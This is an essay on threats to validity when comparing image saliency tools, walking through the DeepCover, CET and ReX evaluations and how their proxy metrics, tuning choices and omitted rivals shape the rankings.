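# Threats to validity in comparing saliency tools: proxy metrics, tuning and missing rivals

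## What a comparison of saliency tools measures and how it can mislead

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. Most classifiers are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a network's learned numbers why it gave a picture a particular label. A saliency tool, also called an attribution method, scores each part of an input for its importance to the model's output. The scores for one input form a saliency map, which researchers usually draw as a heat map over the picture. A wrong map would mislead a doctor who used it to check that a diagnosis rests on the tumour and not on a mark left by the scanner, or a developer who used it to find out why a model made a mistake.

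Dozens of saliency tools exist, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six tools on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). A paper that introduces a new tool therefore nearly always compares it with older ones.

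### How the tools produce a map

Some tools use the gradient of the confidence with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the confidence changes when that pixel changes slightly. The gradient can miss a pixel that matters, because the confidence may already have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their tool, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a neutral image, such as an all-black one, to the real picture. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel. In the example, the average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1, the whole rise in the output.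 GradientSHAP repeats this from many starting images drawn from the data and averages the results.

Grad-CAM builds its map from the network's internal activations. A convolutional network turns a picture into successive stacks of small grids, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the last stack, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and sets negative totals to zero. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet, and is then stretched to the size of the picture.

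Masking tools don't need access to the model's internals. They cover parts of the picture, run the model again and record its confidence. LIME covers random combinations of superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels), fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as scores. KernelSHAP runs a similar regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each part with its average contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the model's confidence on the masked picture, so a pixel scores high if the confidence tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Extremal fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the mask of that size that changes the confidence most.

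### Why the right answer is usually missing

Datasets rarely contain the ground truth needed to grade a saliency map directly, which is independent knowledge of which parts of the input the model relied on. A photograph's label gives its content, and a hand-drawn box gives the object's position, but neither shows which pixels the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may detect cows by the grass around them, or cars by the road. An accurate map for the cow classifier would highlight the grass, and an evaluator who compared it with the cow's outline would mark it down.

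Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the problem with a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where Integrated Gradients highlighted part of the leaf as well as the insect. The tool could be wrong, or it could be correctly showing that the model uses leaves to recognise butterflies. They report that no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of a faulty tool, a faulty model and altering the picture, so they argued for their tool from axioms instead. Nine years later, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) still face this problem in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. They note that their brain scans and photographs come with annotations for where the target is, but that no such annotations exist for what the model used.

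Even full knowledge of the model may not determine a single correct saliency map. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. If Integrated Gradients starts from (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. If it starts from (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit, because only that input changes along the way. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the input with different starting points, and the model does not determine which one to use.

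### The scores that take its place

Researchers lack ground truth, so they use proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for agreement with it. Many of these are meant to measure faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) warns that the proxies, like the tools themselves, are often based on intuition.

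Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion score. An evaluator removes pixels by setting them to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. Evaluators treat a lower score as better, reasoning that confidence should fall quickly if the map ranks the important pixels first.

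Take a picture of four pixels and two rival maps of it:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Confidence, map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each step has a width of 0.25, and its area is that width times the mean of the two confidences at its ends. For map A this gives 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.2625. For map B it gives 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.35 + 0.1) = 0.4875. Map A wins because covering its top pixel lowered the model's confidence by 0.6. We can't tell from the area whether the model relied on that pixel in the intact picture or only reacted badly to the hole in it.

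The insertion score reverses the procedure. The evaluator starts from a blank or blurred picture, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and again takes the area under the curve, but now a higher score is better. Suppose that map B ranks the four pixels in the opposite order to map A, and that a blank pixel has the same value in both tests. Then the insertion curve for A is the deletion curve for B read backwards: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, with an area of 0.4875. Map B gets 0.2625, so A scores better again. On real pictures the two scores can disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE does well on one score and the paper's own tool on the other.

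Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a published score may cover only part of the curve. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so deletion scores from two papers may not be comparable.

Explanation size measures how much of the picture the model needs to give its original label, and smaller is considered better. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that suffices for that label when every other pixel has the background colour. Finding a minimal set is computationally intractable, so they add pixels in ranked order until the label returns and take the share of pixels added as the explanation size. If the label in the four-pixel picture returns at a confidence of 0.5,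 map A needs two pixels (50%), while map B needs all four because its first three raise the confidence only to 0.3.

When somebody has marked a region as the right answer, evaluators can score a saliency map by its intersection over union (IoU) with that region, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A map that selects 40 pixels, 30 of them inside a marked region of 60, has an IoU of 30/70, or about 0.43. Chockler and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a hit, a level that two regions of equal size reach when they share two thirds of their area. IoU is only as good as the marked region. If that region is the outline of an object, a high IoU shows that the tool found the object, but not necessarily what the model used.

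The literature uses "baseline" in two senses, which causes needless confusion. For Sundararajan and colleagues, a baseline is a neutral input that represents the absence of a feature, such as a black image. When Selvaraju and colleagues write that Grad-CAM outperforms baselines, they mean other tools. Sarpong and Commey use both senses within one survey. Below, a replacement value is whatever an evaluator or a tool puts in place of a removed pixel (black, grey, blur or noise), and a rival is a tool or simple procedure that a saliency tool is compared with.

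### Three questions to ask of a ranking

Chockler and colleagues ended the evaluation of their tool, CET, by acknowledging three threats to the evaluation's validity: the score might not track what it stands for, the result might not hold under other settings, and the winner might not beat other rivals. Most comparisons of saliency tools face the same threats. Social scientists have names for such threats, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) adapts to machine learning. The names are useful for saliency tools, although the fit is rough in places.

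A study has construct validity if the quantities it measures reflect the concepts in its research question. Imagine a model that answers "bus" whenever both headlights or both wheels are visible. One explanation picks out the two headlights. Shown alone, they produce the label, but covering them changes nothing because the wheels are still visible. Another explanation picks out one headlight and one wheel. Shown alone, they don't produce the label, but covering them removes it because neither pair is complete. The first explanation therefore scores better on a test that keeps only the selected parts, and the second scores better on a test that removes them, even though neither test contains a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can occur between any two of three established measures of faithfulness, and conclude that choosing a measure "is not a neutral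 measurement choice". Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that even within a single measure, the ranking of tools changed with the replacement value.

A more modest check is reliability, the consistency of a test's results. Fresz and colleagues rank the tools on each image and use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agree. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image yields the same ranking. An alpha near 0 means that the rankings look random, so the best tool on average is a poor guide to the best tool for the next image. A high alpha is necessary for a valid score but far from sufficient, because a test can be wrong in the same way every time.

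The question about settings is mainly one of internal validity, or whether an observed difference reflects a real causal effect. When a new tool wins, the method may be better, or its developers may have given it a better configuration (the number of samples, the patch size, the stopping rule). The first comparison scored by deletion and insertion has this problem. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE beats LIME on the network ResNet50 in both deletion (0.1076 to 0.1217, where lower is better) and insertion (0.7267 to 0.6940). But they ran RISE with 8,000 masks, a number they had picked empirically for that network, and LIME with the 1,000 samples set in its published code. RISE's lead may come partly from the method and partly from the larger number of samples, and these scores can't be used to tell how much comes from each.

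Tuning does more damage when researchers try out configurations on the same images they later report results for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the general point that a benchmark score generalises only if the evaluation data and the tested model are independent, and that repeated use of the same data destroys this independence. A tool tuned this way may do worse on new images, which weakens the comparison's external validity too. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues avoided the problem with little extra work by choosing their configuration on a separate set of images before running the final test.

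External validity is the extent to which a finding carries over from the cases studied to the cases of interest. Calling a tool the best available extends a result from the few rivals tested to every tool that a reader might use instead. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared their tool with eight rivals but left a masking tool called Score-CAM out of the main comparison because it ran roughly eight times slower. That choice is sensible for readers who need fast maps, but it makes the results less useful to a hospital that could wait a few more seconds per scan. Comparisons can also leave out weak rivals, such as a random ranking of the pixels. Poolpol and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which several tools did about as well as a random ranking. If only those tools were compared, one would still come first, and readers couldn't tell from the table that it did about as well as chance.

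## DeepCover and CET, 2020 and 2021: the three threats in one evaluation

CET grew out of an earlier tool called DeepCover. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepCover works and was presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2020. All three CET authors worked on it. The two papers share a definition of an explanation, a set of test images and some results, so CET's evaluation is easier to judge after looking at DeepCover's.

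### DeepCover: random masks and fault localisation

DeepCover adapts statistical fault localisation, a method for finding bugs. A programmer runs a program on many test inputs and records which lines of code ran in each test and whether the test passed. The programmer first checks the lines that ran mostly in failing tests. DeepCover uses pixels instead of lines of code. It covers a random selection of pixels, runs the classifier on the altered picture and counts the test as failed if the label changes.

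Sun and colleagues make 2,000 altered copies of each picture. In the first copy they cover a fifth of the pixels. The tool then raises the covered share by a sixth of the picture after each copy that keeps the label and lowers it by the same amount after each copy that loses it. This keeps the numbers of passed and failed tests roughly balanced, a rule of thumb in software debugging.

A formula then turns the test results into a score for each pixel. Sun and colleagues use four formulas from the bug-finding literature. One of them, called Ochiai, amounts to

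score = L / √(F × C)

where C counts the copies that hide the pixel, F counts the copies that lose the label, and L counts the copies that do both. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 copies lose the label and that 500 copies hide a certain pixel. If 400 of those 500 lose the label, the pixel scores 400/√(1,000 × 500), or about 0.57. If only 250 of them do, which is what chance would produce, it scores 0.35. (Sun and colleagues print the definitions with hidden and visible pixels the other way round. Taken literally, that would put the important pixels last.)

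DeepCover then adds pixels in ranked order until the original label returns, and presents the added pixels as the explanation. The measurement of explanation size adds pixels in the same way.

On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, DeepCover explained nearly 40% of the labels with no more than a tenth of the pixels. Sun and colleagues call this twice as good as the runner-up, Extremal. The other rivals were LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and RISE. In a second test, which started from intact photographs, covering the 2% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest changed the label in 60% of the photographs. Extremal needed 4% to do the same. Sun and colleagues didn't want to rely on small size alone, citing research that people prefer explanations with some redundancy, so they also built a test with a planted answer.

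### The planted red panda

They pasted part of a picture of a red panda at random onto other pictures and collected 1,000 composites that both VGG16 and MobileNet label "red panda". They reason that whatever led the classifier to this label must lie within the pasted pixels. They then compared the pasted pixels with each tool's highest-ranked pixels, using cut-offs from 1% to 100% of the picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which the overlap, measured as IoU, reached a given level.

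| IoU of at least | DeepCover | Extremal | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 70.7% | 55.8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 54.9% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports the 76.7% and the six-point lead over Extremal. Both depend on counting an IoU of 0.5 as a success. At 0.6, Extremal drops from 707 pictures to 215, and RISE overtakes it with 429. At 0.7, RISE comes first with 257 pictures, followed by DeepCover with 98 and Extremal with 22. The saliency maps are the same at all three thresholds. Sun and colleagues remark that RISE seems to locate the panda more precisely when it finds it, but they still describe DeepCover as topping the list.

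Nobody knows how much of the panda the networks used, so it is hard to say which threshold matters most. If a network recognises the animal by its face, and the face makes up a third of the pasted pixels, a map that highlights only the face has an IoU of one third and fails at every threshold. To reach 0.7, a tool has to mark most of the animal. Yet Sun and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the label, so a tool that followed their definition perfectly could do badly on their panda test.

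Another of their experiments suggests that this is a real possibility. They ran DeepCover, but no rival tools, on a face-recognition network that an attacker had "trojaned" so that it misbehaved whenever a small square appeared in the corner of the picture. The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest overlapped the square with an IoU of at least 0.5 in as many as 80% of cases. But Sun and colleagues concluded that only a small part of the square caused the misbehaviour.

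The strangest result in the table is Grad-CAM's zero, which means it never reached an IoU of 0.5 in 1,000 attempts. Sun and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, RISE and Extremal from a software library called TorchRay, whose creators, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, had already compared the three tools in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). They used the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring point of the map falls on the object. On one standard set of photographs with VGG16, Grad-CAM hit the object 86.6% of the time, RISE 86.9% and Extremal 88.0%. The pointing game is easier than the panda test, because a map can peak in the right place and still spread too widely for a good IoU. Even so, it would be odd for a tool that does nearly as well as RISE in the pointing game to fail on every picture in the panda test while RISE succeeds on more than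 half.

A mistake in the setup is a plausible cause. Grad-CAM users have to choose a layer of the network, and in Fong and Vedaldi's example for the TorchRay library, the user types in the layer's name. TorchRay's documentation also shows that maps aren't enlarged to the size of the picture unless the user asks. A badly chosen layer, or a 14 × 14 map misaligned with a 224 × 224 picture, could produce a zero. Sun and colleagues give the exact version of the library but neither of these settings, so the cause remains unknown. They took the panda results, including Grad-CAM's failure, as support for the benchmark, but such an implausible zero is a better reason to check the code. In later work by the same group, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), Grad-CAM gives the second-smallest explanations among nine tools on ResNet50.

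Extremal may have had a milder form of the same problem. It looks for the best mask of a given area, and TorchRay's default is a single mask covering 10% of the picture. The IoU of two regions can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. With a 10% mask, an IoU of 0.7 is possible only if the panda covers between 7% and about 14% of the picture. An IoU of 0.5 is possible from 5% to 20%. That could account for some of Extremal's drop from 70.7% to 2.2%. Fong and colleagues knew that one near-binary mask gives no real ranking of pixels, so for the pointing game they added up masks of four areas and blurred the sum. Sun and colleagues don't report which areas they used.

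### How CET scores a picture

Chockler and colleagues designed CET for pictures in which something blocks part of the object, such as a person walking into the scene or dirt on the lens. The evidence for the label may then lie in separate parts of the picture. They thought older tools had been tuned to ImageNet photographs, where the object is usually in full view. CET replaced DeepCover's random masks with a systematic search.

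CET first divides the picture into four blocks, which the authors call superpixels although, unlike LIME's, they needn't follow the contents of the picture. There are 15 ways to cover at least one of the four blocks, and CET runs the classifier on each. It then gives every block a degree of responsibility for the label,

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other blocks that CET has to cover before this block becomes decisive. A block is decisive if the label survives while the block is visible and changes once CET covers it too. If covering the block on its own changes the label, k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If the block never becomes decisive, its responsibility is 0. The definition comes from research on causation, where it deals with outcomes that have a backup cause.

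Suppose the blocks are A, B, C and D, and the label survives as long as A or B is visible. Covering A alone changes nothing, because B is still visible. If CET covers B first, the label survives, but covering A as well then removes it. One other block had to be covered first, so k = 1 and A gets 1/2. B gets 1/2 by the same reasoning. Covering C or D never changes the label, so both get 0. Of the 15 altered pictures, 11 keep the label and 4 lose it.

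The values change with the amount of redundancy in the picture. If the classifier needed both A and B, each would be decisive on its own and get 1. If any one of A, B and C were enough, each would get 1/3. A test that covered one block at a time would miss A and B entirely in the original example, which is a good argument for CET's approach. (The pseudo-code in the preprint leaves out the condition that covering the block must change the label. Without it, C and D would score as high as A and B.)

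Next, CET splits every block that has some responsibility into four smaller blocks and repeats the procedure. In the example, it would drop C and D and split A and B. It stops when a block's height or width falls below a tenth of the picture's, or when all four blocks have the same responsibility. CET then divides each block's responsibility evenly among its pixels. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a quarter of the picture has 12,544 pixels, so a responsibility of 1/2 adds about 0.00004 to each. In a block of 14 × 14 pixels, the same responsibility adds about 0.0026 to each, 64 times as much. Pixels in small blocks kept through several rounds therefore rank highest.

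A single division of the picture can mislead. If the object is exactly in the middle, all four quarters may be equally responsible and give CET no information. CET therefore repeats the process with N random divisions and combines the results. In the paper's example, a bus has an obstruction in front of it. One division gives a coarse map that highlights the front of the bus. With more divisions, the map becomes sharper and avoids the obstruction.

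CET extracts its explanation from the ranking in the same way as DeepCover. The explanation is sufficient for the label by construction, but it may be larger than necessary. Sun and colleagues had pointed out that a pixel added early can become redundant once later pixels are added, and the procedure never removes it.

### CET's results

Chockler and colleagues tested CET on three kinds of pictures. The first was photographs of partly hidden objects, classified by a network designed for such cases. They had no ground truth for these, so they measured explanation size instead. Given only the top 20% of pixels in CET's ranking, the network still gave the correct label 80% of the time. They describe this as 20% better than DeepCover, the only rival in this test.

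For the second test, they made a set of images called Photobombing by planting an obstruction in ImageNet photographs and recording which pixels it covered. This gives partial ground truth, because the obstruction shouldn't be part of the explanation, but it doesn't show what the classifier relied on. More than 60% of CET's explanations had no overlap with the obstruction, almost 20 percentage points better than RISE, which came second. CET also had the smallest explanations. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the obstruction much more.

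The 60% is hard to interpret without a comparison with chance. A tiny patch placed at random would miss an obstruction that covers a tenth of the picture about nine times out of ten, so CET's explanations have an advantage on the overlap test simply because they are small. Size can't fully explain the results, because DeepCover also had smaller explanations than RISE and still did worse on overlap. But Chockler and colleagues didn't include random explanations of the same size as CET's, which would have shown how much of CET's lead came from choosing the right pixels.

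The third test reused the red panda pictures to check that CET also works when nothing hides the object. At an IoU above 0.5, CET found the panda in 72.3% of cases, behind DeepCover at 76.7% and ahead of Extremal at 70.7% and RISE at 55.8%. The paper introduces these figures by saying that CET "has the best performance", which the figures contradict. It then says that DeepCover did best and that CET is nearly on par with it.

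CET's lead over Extremal is too small to mean much. If the test again used all 1,000 pictures, the 1.6-point lead amounts to 16 pictures, and the standard error of a difference between two such percentages is about 2 points (treating the two sets of results as independent). The rivals' scores match the 2020 table to the decimal, so the authors may have reused them, along with whatever mask area they had used for Extremal. The preprint reports results only at the 0.5 threshold, so it doesn't show how CET performs at 0.7, where RISE beat DeepCover by a wide margin in 2020.

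### The three admissions

Chockler and colleagues admit that few benchmark images come with ground truth, so they used proxies such as explanation size and overlap with planted obstructions.

Explanation size suits CET particularly well because it measures nearly the same thing CET uses to rank parts of the picture. CET ranks them by whether the label survives when it covers other parts with a background colour, and the size test counts how many pixels it takes to bring the label back against a background colour. RISE weights masked pictures by the model's confidence, so one that only just keeps the label counts for less than one that keeps it with near certainty. The size test ignores that difference. Extremal blurs the rest of the picture while it searches for its mask, so a test on a plain background puts its pixels in different conditions from those used to choose them. Either RISE or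 Extremal could describe the model well by its own standard and still need more pixels than CET.

This advantage doesn't explain why CET beat DeepCover, which defines and extracts explanations the same way. DeepCover's explanations were still larger than CET's on the pictures with obstructions, so CET's gain there probably does come from its new ranking.

Chockler and colleagues also deserve credit for using several measures that can disagree. On the Photobombing pictures, DeepCover did better than RISE on size, but RISE did better on overlap with the obstruction, and they rightly concluded that one measure isn't enough. They also published the panda result, in which their new tool lost to their old one.

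They also admit that they ran CET with "one particular heuristic configuration that may be overfitted", which used four blocks per division, a stopping size of a tenth of the picture's height or width, and N = 50 starting divisions. They don't explain how they chose these values or whether they looked at the test pictures when choosing them. The preprint's only evidence on N is the series of maps for the bus. It has no evidence on the stopping size, which could easily matter in a test where the planted object has a limited range of sizes. Overfitting is therefore possible, but the preprint doesn't show whether it happened or how large the effect would be.

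The DeepCover paper is more informative on this point. Sun and colleagues also chose their settings empirically and warned that they might have overfitted them, but they checked one of the settings. Cutting the number of altered copies from 2,000 to 200 enlarged explanations by only 3% of the picture's pixels on average, so DeepCover's small explanations didn't depend much on using many samples. A similar check for CET would have needed only a few more runs with different values of N.

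Neither paper gives the rivals' settings in comparable detail. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for RISE on VGG16, but the CET preprint doesn't make clear whether RISE got that many. The admission about configuration covers only CET, although a poorly configured rival would distort the ranking just as much. Grad-CAM's zero shows how large that distortion might be.

Finally, Chockler and colleagues write that they compared CET with the most recent tools but that many others "might, in theory, deliver better performance". They ran DeepCover, Extremal and RISE, but not the other three leading tools listed in their introduction, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. These three were available, since Sun and colleagues had run them a year earlier.

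DeepCover's earlier wins over the omitted tools don't justify leaving them out, because those wins were on pictures without obstructions. On the Photobombing pictures, DeepCover fell behind RISE in avoiding the obstruction, although it had beaten RISE on explanation size in 2020 and on the panda test at 0.5. A ranking from ordinary photographs evidently doesn't carry over to obstructed ones, for which the authors claim a clear advantage. LIME or Grad-CAM could have come first or second on the obstructed pictures. LIME and SHAP are also missing from the 2020 panda table, so the two papers contain no panda result for either.

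### What changed in the published version

The paper appeared at the ICCV conference in October 2021 under a new title, *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021). It renames CET as DC-Causal and the 2020 method as DC-SBFL, and DeepCover is now the name of the software that contains DC-Causal. The algorithm and its configuration are the same as in the preprint. DeepCover later became ReX, according to *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023).

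The number of rivals rose from three to seven. The four new ones all work backwards through the network from its output: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and relative attributing propagation. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are still missing, and the introduction no longer lists them as leading tools. The authors argue that SHAP's running time can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. That is true of exact Shapley values, but the software people use approximates them, and Sun and colleagues had run it.

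On the panda test, the tool fell from second of four in the preprint to a "(very close) third" in the published paper, which added four rivals but gives no percentages for this test. If the earlier scores still stood, one of the added tools must have overtaken it, within months of the authors' warning that untested tools might do better.

For the photographs with partly hidden objects, the published version adds a measurement of explanation size. The new method's explanations contain less than 13% of the pixels on average, compared with 37.8% for the 2020 method. This large difference between two tools that share a definition and an extraction procedure is the best evidence in either version that the new ranking produces smaller explanations. On the Photobombing pictures, the result is almost unchanged, with over 60% of explanations free of overlap, 20 points more than for RISE.

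One sentence about those pictures now states that DC-Causal's explanations are smaller than those of RISE but overlap the obstruction more. This contradicts the sentence before it, which reports much less overlap for DC-Causal than for RISE. The preprint made the same remark about DeepCover. Most likely, somebody replaced the wrong name when the tools were renamed, so the preprint's version is the one to follow.

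The authors also checked their explanations against exact ones on pictures of 4 × 4 pixels and found that more than 96% were optimal. An exact search is possible at that size because 16 pixels have only 65,536 subsets. This is a useful test of the code, but a greedy procedure has far more opportunity to go wrong on a picture with 50,176 pixels.

The other check varied the colour that the tool uses to cover pixels. This matters particularly in the Photobombing test. If the obstruction is black and the tool also covers pixels with black, covering the obstruction leaves the picture unchanged, so the obstruction can't receive any responsibility, however the model treats it. Chockler and colleagues tried colours from black to white, and the average overlap between their explanations and the obstruction varied by less than 4%, so their result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky match of colours.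 They don't report this check for RISE or the other rivals.

The published paper omits the section on threats to validity. The authors still write that there is no single best way to evaluate an explanation and that they use size as a proxy where ground truth is missing. The paper also omits the warnings about an overfitted configuration and about better tools the authors hadn't tried, although its tests still use a single configuration and leave out LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM.

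## ReX, 2026: the same team tests again with other rivals and measures

In June 2026, Chockler and colleagues published *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, presenting ReX, the current form of CET. ReX still covers combinations of four blocks, splits the blocks that matter and adds pixels in ranked order until the label returns, but the evaluation is almost entirely new. The team tested ReX on ResNet50, ConvNext (a newer convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer that divides a picture into fixed patches). The pictures came from ImageNet, the Photobombing set and two collections with object outlines (Pascal VOC and ECSSD).

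ReX had eight rivals on ResNet50. Seven of them also appear in the results for the other two networks: Grad-CAM, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and NoiseTunnel. NoiseTunnel adds random noise to copies of the picture, runs Integrated Gradients on each copy and averages the maps.

With ResNet50 and ImageNet, ReX needed an average of 3.3% of the pixels to restore the label, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for LIME. ReX's insertion score was 1.11. Scores above 1 are possible because the authors divide each confidence by the network's confidence in the intact picture, which is sometimes lower than its confidence in a part. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognises with a confidence of 0.6 in the full photograph and 0.757 in a selected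 part, so the normalised confidence for that part is 0.757/0.6, or 1.26.

ReX did much worse on deletion. GradientSHAP had the best score, 0.098, and ReX came sixth of nine with 0.340. The table gives the results for ConvNext. Its last column is for the Photobombing pictures and the others are for ImageNet. The last column shows the share of each explanation that lies outside the planted obstruction, so higher is better.

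| Tool | Explanation size | Insertion | Deletion | Outside obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.029 | 0.879 | 0.349 | 0.975 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.034 | 0.861 | 0.441 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.049 | 0.823 | 0.475 | 0.895 |
| RISE | 0.062 | 0.806 | 0.514 | 0.902 |
| NoiseTunnel | 0.112 | 0.768 | 0.189 | 0.876 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.139 | 0.706 | 0.168 | 0.850 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.341 | 0.499 | 0.347 | 0.878 |
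| KernelSHAP | 0.436 | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.918 |

The authors report superior performance for ReX except on deletion, but their tables contain other exceptions. On the Photobombing pictures, LIME has a better insertion score than ReX with both ConvNext (0.864 to 0.848) and ViT (0.737 to 0.688). On ECSSD with ConvNext, 68% of the average Grad-CAM explanation lies inside the object's outline, compared with 57% for ReX, which comes fourth. On VOC with the same network, ReX leads by a wide margin, with 63% compared with 36% for the runner-up.

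### The case against the deletion score

Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion score doesn't show that an explanation is bad. Their example is a photograph of a starfish, on which ReX scores 0.97 for insertion and 0.32 for deletion. ReX's map has four separate peaks, and from each one they extracted an explanation that is enough on its own for the model to answer "starfish". Removing one explanation leaves three others, so the model's confidence stays high for a long time as pixels are deleted. On a picture of a bison, where the map has a single peak, the deletion score is only 0.1. In their view, treating a low deletion score as good assumes that the picture has only one explanation, or that the tool finds only one.

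Fewer pictures have several explanations when each explanation must preserve more of the model's confidence. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduced MultEX, a tool that searches ReX's map for explanations that share no pixels. With ResNet50, MultEX found only one explanation for 333 of 3,923 ImageNet pictures. When each explanation also had to keep 90% of the original confidence, that number rose to 2,052, just over half. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) had already reported about two explanations per picture when they could share no patches, and about five when they could share one.

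The stricter count matters more for the deletion score, which measures confidence rather than the label. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, a small set of pixels is enough for the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. If only an explanation like that remained, the normalised confidence would be about 0.07, which would add little to the area under the curve. The remaining explanations must usually keep much more of the confidence to raise a score above 0.3. By MultEX's stricter count, nearly half of the pictures have at least two such explanations.

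All the tools explained the same pictures, with the same redundancy. Multiple explanations can make every tool's score worse, but the authors need a further reason why ReX scored worse than GradientSHAP, which scored 0.098.

The order in which a map ranks the explanations could provide one. Suppose that a picture has four regions, each covering 5% of it, and that any one of them is enough for the label as long as more than half of its pixels are visible. Two maps mark exactly the same pixels as important but rank them in different orders. The first finishes each region before starting the next, so the label survives until 17.5% of the picture is gone (three whole regions and half of the fourth). The second alternates between the regions and does better on deletion, because the label disappears at 10%, when half of each region is gone. The first does better on insertion, because it restores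 the label after about 2.5% of the picture, while the second needs about 10%.

ReX probably produces maps more like the first one. In the paper's example of a bus with a person in front of it, the map has two peaks after a few rounds, one on either side of the person. After 100 rounds, the peak at the rear tyre dominates. The authors are therefore right that a good map can have a high deletion score. But someone who wants to know what would change the network's classification has good reason to prefer the second map, and the deletion score would help them find it.

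The paper also makes a stronger claim, which is less convincing given its own tables. It says a low deletion score requires deletion to be close to random once the first explanation has gone, so that it breaks up the others. But KernelSHAP's ranking looks random throughout, for reasons given below, and its deletion score is 0.406, worse than ReX's 0.349 and far worse than GradientSHAP's 0.168. Random removal evidently doesn't lower the network's confidence quickly, so GradientSHAP's ranking must contain some information about which pixels lower it when removed.

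Rejecting a measure on which its own tool does badly is also awkward for a team, especially one that used to accept the idea behind the measure. In 2021, Chockler and colleagues described counting how many top-ranked pixels must be masked before the label changes, and wrote, "Good explanations require very little masking." The same paper noted that a picture can have several explanations. An early preprint of the ReX paper even reversed the usual reading of the deletion score. It called a high score desirable for pictures with several explanations and counted the low scores of Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP against those tools. The published version marks the lowest score as best, as is usual, and adds that the team doesn't consider the measure robust.

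To the team's credit, it published the unflattering scores. ReX also doesn't always do badly on deletion. With ConvNext, it beats Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE on all four image sets.

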